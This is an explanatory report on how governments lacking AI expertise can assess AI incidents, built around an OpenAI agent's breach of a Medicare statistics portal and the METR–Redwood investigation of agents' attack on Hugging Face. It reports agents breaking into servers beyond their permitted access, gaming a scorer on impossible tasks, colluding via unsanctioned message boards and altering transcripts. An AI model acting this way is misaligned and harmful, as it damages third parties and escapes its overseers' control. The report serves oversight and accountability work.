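# Independent assessment of AI incidents for governments without technical expertise

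## What a government without AI expertise lacks when an incident happens

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or breaches a limit set for it. For example, a hospital program might misread scans, or an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line) might break into a computer that its operators never meant it to access. After an incident, somebody has to make an assessment, a reasoned judgement of what happened, why, how serious it was and what may follow. This is usually the developer, the company that trains the system, because the developer holds most of the records. Some governments employ people who can check the developer's account, but most have to take it on trust or ask a stronger state for help.

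Few small states can trace a cyberattack, forecast a famine or investigate an airliner crash on their own, and outside bodies already do part of that work for them. Organisations that no government owns or directs, with staff and reach in several countries, might be able to do the same for AI incidents. Whether they can depends first on what an affected government lacks. Australia in 2026 is an unusually well-documented example.

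### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was running an internal test in which an AI agent had to research public spending on medicine. The agent ran on an unreleased model without the safeguards that public models usually have. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what followed through almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June Canberra time (18 June in the United States, which is why press reports give two dates), it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Researchers use this portal to look up aggregate figures on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, which the agency Services Australia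 runs.

OpenAI's security team later described the method in an email to the agency. The public reporting interface, a page for looking up statistics, also let anyone run commands on the server without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. The team had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back in.

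Nobody at Services Australia noticed the Medicare breach. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed its old records after its agents attacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, in July. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an address the agency keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September with help from penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by trying to break in. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

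Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September and said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI attributed the delay between discovering the breach and giving notice to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It apologised in writing on 28 September, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Asked why nobody had rung a minister, Kwon said staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good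 enough’*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so this detail needs some caution, but if it is right, the meeting took place when OpenAI's security team already had a record of the breach and the government still had no formal notice of it.

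In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies and announced a new AI safety regulator, with legislation due in 2027, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The Australian Federal Police had opened no criminal investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime to them.

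As far as the public record shows, nobody knew about the breach from 19 June until mid-August, and then only OpenAI knew until the email of 10 September. Services Australia could then test the flaw and examine its own server, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national signals intelligence and cyber security agency, took part in the forensic examination. But examining the server could not have established what task the intruding AI system had, which safeguards its developer had left off, what it had tried elsewhere first, or whether a person had told it to break in. Those answers were in OpenAI's transcript, the record of what an AI system wrote, reasoned and did during one run. OpenAI offered to brief Services Australia and provide supporting evidence, but the company under examination still chose what to hand over.

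Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported. This is telling because Australia is rich and well defended. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works round the clock, and Marles has called the country's cyber agencies among the best in the world. With these resources, Services Australia confirmed the flaw within five days of getting the email, but it had not detected the flaw in the twelve weeks before. A poorer state would also have been unaware of the breach, and might have lacked the people to check the email once it came. It might even have missed the email, which sat unread for a day and a half in Canberra.

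### Five separate jobs

Investigating an incident involves at least five kinds of work, and a government may be able to do one well and another not at all.

A government first has to detect an incident, and the evidence may be on the victim's machines, in the developer's records or in public. Finding it on the victim's machines takes ordinary security staff and good logs. Searching the developer's records can take far more. In the week before the Sydney hearing, OpenAI said its own AI models were helping it review around 50 petabytes of data, on about 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Australia gave its AI Safety Institute A$30 million, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. At the exchange rate Information Age used, that would pay for about six weeks of OpenAI's search. Anthropic, a rival developer, told the same hearing that it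 had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised entry into Australian government systems. That may well be true, but only Anthropic was in a position to check.

Outsiders have a better chance of investigating an AI incident when it leaves public traces. In September 2026, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective published a report on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers where OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages. The wiki had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade, and the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Moderators had started deleting the pages in June, so four researchers rebuilt them from the edit history. They also noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site by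 people or entities with ties to known OpenAI addresses, and inferred that employees had probably learned of the agents and shut them down (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. The researchers did not need the company's cooperation, but they relied on the wiki's public history of every change, which a government statistics server does not have. They would probably not have found the Medicare breach, because the agent only read files and left one small test file on a machine they had no right to enter.

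Once somebody knows that an intrusion happened, the government has to attribute it. If an AI system was involved, that means finding out whose system it was, and whether it acted against its instructions or a person directed it. Network addresses and writing habits can help identify the owner. To answer the second question, an investigator needs the instructions, the transcript and enough experience of AI agents to judge whether the system departed from what it was told to do. Kwon told the committee that agents can do such things by accident, "which is what happened here", and that others might do them on purpose. The two could look identical from the server's side. The difference matters to a foreign ministry, because an accident calls for a complaint to a company, while a deliberate break-in might be the work of a hostile state. Nobody had to investigate this in the Medicare case, because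 the developer came forward. A government could not count on that if the agent ran on a stolen model, or on one that anybody can download.

The government also has to explain why the incident happened, and even the developer's own explanation can change. OpenAI at first treated the Hugging Face attack as mainly a security problem, but later concluded that models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" had driven it, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. (Misaligned here means doing what the people in charge did not intend.) The two explanations lead to different remedies. If weak security was the cause, isolating the test environment better will be enough. If training has produced models that get around obstacles whenever a task is hard, the problem will recur wherever such a model meets an obstacle. An investigator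 trying to determine which explanation is right would want the design of the test, the way training rewarded the model, the safeguards in force and, ideally, the chance to run the same model again on the same task. This kind of root-cause investigation is broader than a reconstruction of events and needs machine-learning researchers as well as security staff.

Half of the explanation lies on the victim's side, and Australia could supply that half. The Medicare portal was a legacy system, and the minister for government services asked for its data to move to a better-protected platform, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported in September. The Home Affairs department has since ordered a stocktake of systems across government by March 2027, to look for configuration weaknesses that AI agents could exploit, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.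 A poorer government with older systems would find many weaknesses in such a stocktake, and could do much of it without knowing how a language model works.

The Australian record suggests that the severity of an incident is harder to judge than it sounds. In September Marles called the impact "relatively minor". He also said that the agents' contact with three other websites, including that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared to have been "entirely normal" and to have involved only public information. By the hearing on 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites. According to Information Age's account of the tabled papers, the agent had tried to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare. Marles may have been right that the agent obtained only public information there,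 but a minister would want to know about even a failed attempt before reassuring the public.

Severity has two meanings. One is the damage, which the victim can largely measure. In this incident it was aggregate statistics and internal file names, with no patient records found so far. The other is what the incident indicates about the system behind it. Albanese made this distinction in November when he called the direct implications minor but said that in other areas they might be more serious. To judge the second kind of severity, a government needs a base rate, meaning how often such an event occurs among all the cases examined. Here, it would need to know in how many of OpenAI's tests an agent met a refusal and stopped, and in how many it went on. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents, and MeriTalk reports that it will generally withhold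 names where that protects the affected parties. A government that was notified can therefore read its own notice but cannot compare it with the others.

The last job is early warning, which means giving notice that harm is likely or under way in time for someone to act. The evidence has to come from several victims at once, or from someone who can watch the systems while they run. OpenAI says that it now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet, and that this let it alert the state government of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. That is a large improvement on 83 days, but the warning went to a state whose website the agent had already entered, and it is less useful to the next government at risk. OpenAI has explained that government sites are among those affected partly because research tasks often direct models towards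 authoritative sources of public information. Statistics offices, health ministries and central banks around the world run such sites. The most helpful warning in August would have described the kind of interface that had failed and how the agent had used it, so that anyone running a similar portal could act on it.

Outsiders can sometimes give such warnings. In October, international security researchers used AI to find vulnerabilities in a popular programming language, and operators took several Australian government websites down and urgently patched them. The researchers didn't need permission because they could study the language themselves, but nobody outside OpenAI can study an unreleased OpenAI model unless the company allows it.

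### How unevenly states are equipped

In July 2026 the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, a body of independent experts, found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Specialised public bodies are also rare. When governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, its members were the European Union and nine of the UN's 193 member states, with Kenya the only African country among them. These figures understate the real coverage, because some states outside the network have since built similar institutes and EU members can draw on the Union's office, but most countries would still be without one unless a great many more were built.

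Membership does not imply much power either. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ministers Ayres and Charlton said the institute would evaluate emerging capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks. It had an advisory role and no statutory powers, and it learned of the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email, as did the rest of the senior government. Under the November plan, it would carry out independent assessments of AI models for the new regulator. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, responded with a question about staffing: "Where are those people in the plan?" If Australia may lack the staff for these assessments, a government with a tenth of its budget is unlikely to have them.

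Computing power is scarcer still. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about three quarters of the total performance of the large AI computing clusters in its data, and China about 15 per cent. These shares are rough because the sample covers only part of the world's capacity and is more than a year old. An investigator needs computing power to run a model again under the conditions of the incident and to read more transcripts than any human team could. A government can rent machines from a cloud company, but it cannot rent somebody else's unreleased model, and in an incident like the Medicare breach, lack of access to the model limits an investigation more than lack of computing power.

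A government may also lack leverage over the developer, which the number of institutes doesn't measure. OpenAI wants to do business in Australia and sent its chief strategy officer there to apologise in person, but Altman still declined to appear, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* noted. A small state with few paying customers could reasonably expect less, such as an email and a video call.

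### Who has to be told

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such an incident, and that they would welcome mandatory reporting, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, which draws on Reuters. In September, OpenAI had said in a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour.

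Laws on the subject do exist. The table sets out three of them.

| Law | Developers it covers | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Those training models with more than 10^26 computing operations; some further duties apply only above US$500 million in yearly revenue | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
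| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers, on definitions close to California's | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm |

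Illinois has a notification duty of its own in SB 315.

The deadlines are shorter than the 29 days OpenAI took after its security team logged the breach, but they start only once an event counts as reportable, and the thresholds are high. California's SB 53 defines "critical safety incidents" as, in outline, theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception by which a model subverts its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The statute ties catastrophic risk to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than US$1 billion in damage. An agent reading file names on a health statistics server falls far short of the first three categories, and no public information about the Medicare breach suggests the fourth. If the same agent had entered a similar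 portal in Sacramento, SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report it to anyone.

Europe's definition of a serious incident is wider. It includes serious harm to property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, but it would still be hard to apply to the Medicare case. The Act also exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. OpenAI's agent ran on an unreleased model during an internal evaluation, so the exemption might have applied even if the harm had been greater.

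These three laws require no one to notify a foreign state that suffers the harm. California's emergency office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the statute has no provision for sending them abroad. Reports under New York's law go to that state. The EU comes closest, because it separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred. That is the right principle for a victim, but it applies only within the Union. A government elsewhere might still hear of an incident through diplomatic channels, or because the developer chooses to inform it.

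Australia plans to legislate its own standards, which would require frontier developers operating in the country to disclose rapidly or face significant penalties, and to allow independent evaluation of their models. Australia may be able to impose these terms because its market has 27 million fairly rich people. A country whose market matters little to developers might get no reports from the same requirement, because they could leave instead. Even when a government does receive a report, it helps mainly with the first of the five jobs. The government still has to work out whether the report is true, what caused the event and how worried to be.

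A non-state assessor, an organisation that assesses incidents and that no government owns or directs, could offer to do that work. It would be asking officials to trust reasoning they cannot check, which is roughly the position they are already in with the developer. Whether they would be better off depends on four conditions. Independence is the assessor's freedom to choose its questions, reach its findings and publish them without the consent of anyone who has a stake in the result. Funding means who pays the assessor, how much and for how long, and whether a payer who dislikes a finding could stop the money. Access means which evidence, systems and people the assessor may examine, for how long and on what terms. A track record is the assessor's past judgements, each scored against what later proved true.

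## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let outsiders read its agents' transcripts, so the four conditions can be compared with the terms of a real investigation.

On 7 July OpenAI restarted experiments on how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it launched tens of thousands of agents over the next few days. Each was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them began leaving messages for one another. On 11 July some broke into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds more joined in. Hugging Face locked out the last of them on 13 July, contacted the FBI, and made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI and Hugging Face jointly attributed it to OpenAI's models on 21 July, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think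 tank. Hugging Face's forensic timeline lists roughly 17,600 automated actions. These took place over four and a half days according to IST, but two and a half according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The figures may differ because they have different starting points, since the agents started to break out of their test environment about two days before they got into Hugging Face.

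OpenAI then brought in two outside organisations to examine how the agents had behaved. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American non-profit that tests whether AI models could cause catastrophes, and Redwood Research works on methods for controlling AI systems. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, presents their findings and describes at length the terms they worked under.

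### The terms of the investigation

The three investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started a planned two days of work on its premises that evening. In their first draft, they questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI then invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In their second, they pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back again on 15 and 16 August, bringing the total to six days.

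The extra visits changed the result. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators learned only then that a word they had taken for a project phase was usually the name of an agent, and that this agent had organised much of the others' work. If OpenAI had limited them to two days, they would probably have published that mistake in good faith.

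The agreement limited the outside investigators to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how their reasoning developed, whether they tried to conceal their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble questions from a proposal METR had published shortly before, but the agreement left out three of its other topics: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and what might correct it. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the security damage, the company's own inquiry and its planned remedies.

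OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded two events OpenAI had described at the Black Hat security conference: agents using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and a compromise of its own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. Of the five jobs a government needs done after an incident, the seven questions cover attribution well. The only cause they address is the design of the test, and they barely address severity or early warning.

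METR took no payment from OpenAI for this assessment, in line with its standard policy. The policy does allow METR to accept free use of a developer's models, and the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth in six days. At their request, OpenAI also raised the limits on how fast they could use its models. Free use gives a developer less influence over an assessor than a fee would, because it can't be used to pay salaries. But the three investigators could not have got through the material without it, so they depended on the company they were investigating. An assessor who did the same work without free use would need about $400,000, and would still need the transcripts.

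OpenAI also held a redaction right, a contractual power to remove non-public information from the published assessment. The only exception was the general scope and terms of the investigators' engagement, which they could describe without OpenAI's approval. The investigators had one safeguard, a statement at the top of the report in which they assure readers that, apart from the places marked in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. If OpenAI had cut something important and refused any wording that described the gap, the investigators could have used this statement to disclose that.

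The marked places include some of the context on how OpenAI had trained and used the main model in the attack, which someone looking for root causes would most want to read. OpenAI also allowed only thirty quoted passages of the agents' raw reasoning in the public version, while the investigators' private report to the company had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others, and readers have to trust the paraphrases.

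METR needs developers to keep inviting it to investigate. The investigators write in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stand by their substantive claims, and nothing in the report suggests that they suppressed a finding. But a foreign official reading it cannot tell which sentences would have been harsher if METR did not need further invitations.

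### What the investigators found

Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI said it had not intended for production. The other 5 per cent or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, though OpenAI had turned off its safety filters for hacking requests to run the test.

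Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how an automated scorer would mark their work. Early press accounts had given a different motive: The Decoder reported in July that the goal was to steal the solutions to the test. Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the makers of the test, ExploitGym, had unintentionally included programs that cannot be broken into in the way the task demands (an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the total). These agents looked for another way to get a passing mark, and spent much of their effort trying to defeat a check that, as far as the investigators understood, OpenAI had never put in place.

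The agents also worked together to a surprising degree. Of the 533 that were active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent quickly joined the attack. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that it was outside their task and unethical, but they expected it to help the group. One agent sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work from this agent, directly or through others. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would be useful to the rest, even though this was likely to ruin their own chances at the task.

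The investigators' account suggests a problem broader than agents trying to get the answers. It arises when a developer runs thousands of agents at once, gives many of them impossible tasks, and leaves them a way to communicate with each other. If so, OpenAI could not solve it just by storing the answers more securely. A government doesn't need to understand the details of the attack to ask any developer whether it runs agents this way.

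### How far the evidence can carry these findings

OpenAI told the investigators that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that the agents in their data wrote well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90 per cent of what agents did on the board, since many transcripts lacked small pieces. This check is sensible and better than taking OpenAI's word, but both sets of records it compares came from OpenAI. Hugging Face's own logs were outside OpenAI's control, but they were not among the investigators' main sources.

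Agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as small tests, and the investigators could not rule out that they had missed other alterations.

The amount of text was a harder problem. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The investigators left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They checked what they could by hand, but Wijk and colleagues say they had to defer to these tools to a substantial extent. The tools made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which may have made the agents' conduct look better than it was.

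GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they cannot rule out that it lied to them or misled them. They saw no instance of this, and they say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI tools. Other assessors would face the same difficulty with an incident of this size. As a precaution, assessors could have another company's model read a sample of the same transcripts and compare the results, but OpenAI would have to agree to share the transcripts with a competitor's model.

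Some basic facts also remained unknown. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was.

### The dispute over independence

Some critics refused to call this an independent investigation. OpenAI had set the dates, agreed on the questions, held the right to redact and provided free model use, and it could choose not to invite METR next time. These critics argued that no other industry would accept such an inquiry as independent. One objection was that the investigators should have publicly withdrawn once they saw that agents had been coordinating before the main period under study. Others thought the three investigators had done well with what they had, and blamed OpenAI for taking credit for openness while keeping control.

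Wijk and colleagues call the investigation an "excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still running. It let them talk to nine of its researchers in some depth and twice gave them more data when they pointed out that something was missing. No law required OpenAI to do any of this. Without the investigation, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what happened inside its systems and whatever Hugging Face could see from its own side.

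The critics are right that the investigators could not freely choose their questions, and largely right about publication. Their criticism of the findings is weaker. The report includes findings that reflect badly on OpenAI, such as that hundreds of agents running on its models knowingly joined an attack, and it is open about its own gaps. It would be fairer to call it a candid outside analysis of evidence that OpenAI selected. That is still very useful to a government that has nothing else to rely on, provided the government reads the terms of the investigation along with the findings.

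The argument about precedent is harder to settle because it depends on what developers do next. If later investigations get more time and a broader scope, METR's patience will have been justified. But developers that can choose whether to invite outsiders will be most willing when they expect the findings to do them no serious harm, and the incidents they would rather not discuss may never be investigated.

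### What a fuller investigation would need

METR had already proposed a more ambitious approach, according to The Decoder. Developers would log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it thoroughly. The aim would be to trace the behaviour back to training and judge whether the planned remedies would work. IST noted in early August that METR had made clear its work on the Hugging Face attack would be much narrower. The table compares the two.

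| METR's proposal | The August investigation |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | The investigators could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments themselves | About 1,300 transcripts from the message board's users, and no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
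| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| For the most thorough inquiries, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

The missing model is probably the most serious gap. An investigator who can run the model again can change one thing at a time, for example by replacing the impossible tasks with solvable ones, and see whether the behaviour stops. Without the model, the investigators could say that impossible tasks had contributed to the behaviour, but they couldn't test how much.

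METR has done broader work with developers' consent. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their own companies. METR gave the same kind of assurance as in the August report, that none of the four had redacted anything important to its conclusions except where marked in the text. According to The Decoder, the companies supplied their most capable internal models and much non-public information, and METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. This partly addresses the question of a wider pattern, which OpenAI's agreement excluded. The count is still not a base rate, because how often such incidents occur depends on the total number of runs.

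An assessor that holds the secrets of several rival developers is also an attractive target for attackers. On 31 August, METR (2026) described two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them access to public AI models through METR's account, and over three weeks they used credits worth about $600,000. The developer had given METR these credits for free, and METR says this was one reason it failed to notice, since there was no bill to limit spending.

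In May, after a tip-off, METR found that attackers were systematically probing its public systems. During the same period, it had accidentally left unpublished evaluation data accessible, including some sensitive output from AI models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR and its security consultants believe that no attacker reached sensitive data in either incident. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal ones. Publishing this counts in METR's favour, although it first showed the text to several developers and made minor wording changes after their comments.

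In both the March theft and the Medicare breach, a capable organisation failed to notice an intruder for weeks. A government considering giving an assessor copies of its servers would want to ask about the assessor's security as well as its independence, and so would a developer. After a serious leak, an assessor could lose its access everywhere at once.

### The promise to let outsiders stay

Critics of the August report wanted outsiders to have more time and wider access, and in September two developers promised something close to that. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company for long periods. Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". On 29 September the large American developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging among other things to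 work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Apollo Research, which also tests models for developers, welcomed the promises on 30 September in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave little weight to the evaluators' findings when making decisions.

Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, which would rule out this arrangement. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that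 it had also started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, another evaluator, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

The METR team has six people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with what the company produces. He may be right that they cannot cover everything, but a team that can follow its own questions for months should learn things that three people could not learn in six days.

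In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety, for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say which account is correct. But an investigation like the one in August depends on employees who are willing to explain things, and Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak.

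On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (training by reward) run and will set its own priorities within that run. It also plans a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce staff will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests over six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

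Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He approves of all four choices but argues that the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

The published conditions support him. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the Nightingale group that investigated the DSEwiki posts, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI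 replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back.

Apollo's publication terms are clearer than those METR and Redwood described in August. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to an explanation from Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes. Apollo may also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can make the refusal public, and outside readers could learn quite a lot from a list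 of such refusals.

METR now has a role at both companies. It is also looking into Anthropic's own incidents and giving technical support to the EU's AI Office. It has this many roles partly because few organisations can do the work. A government seeking a second opinion on METR's findings would therefore have few alternatives, and those, such as Apollo and Transluce, depend on the same developers for access.

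### What another government could conclude

An official in a country with no AI institute who read the August report on the day it came out could be fairly confident that the agents belonged to OpenAI, because OpenAI admitted it and the transcripts matched the messages. She could also treat the attack as an accident rather than the work of a hostile state, because the agents' original instructions were to use one particular method on their test targets, and the investigators traced the decision to attack Hugging Face through the agents' messages and reasoning. Hugging Face had separately reconstructed the intrusion from its side, which makes it much less likely that the story was invented.

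A government could not conclude from the investigation's report that its own systems were safe, because the investigation did not cover the full extent of the security damage. The Decoder reports that the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms. The report does not establish whether OpenAI's remedies would work, or whether other models had learned the same behavior in training. It also does not assess how serious the attack was. IST, working from published accounts, rated the attack Level 2 on a scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental breakdown of control), and the UN's scientific panel wrote a brief on it.

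Some American authorities could press OpenAI for more. A group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records, and in November California sued it. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested that claim, which concerns the wider pattern that the August agreement left out. Officials in other countries have no such powers over OpenAI. They also have no right to take part in the investigation, as states do after some air crashes.

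The choice of dates also affected Australia, because the agent entered the Medicare portal on 19 June, a week before the first day in scope. OpenAI's security team had recorded that breach by 12 August, three days before the investigators' last visit began. It is not public whether anyone told the investigators about it, and their agreement excluded other incidents anyway. An official in Canberra could have read the whole report on 26 August without learning that an OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government server. OpenAI's email to Services Australia arrived fifteen days later.

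## The UN scientific panel's brief on the same attack

In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its own assessment of the Hugging Face attack. The United Nations General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members, and the panel writes for all UN member states. It did not need an invitation from OpenAI, and as far as is known, it had no agreement that would have let OpenAI limit its questions or remove passages. But the panel also seems not to have seen any of OpenAI's records itself.

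### How states set up the panel

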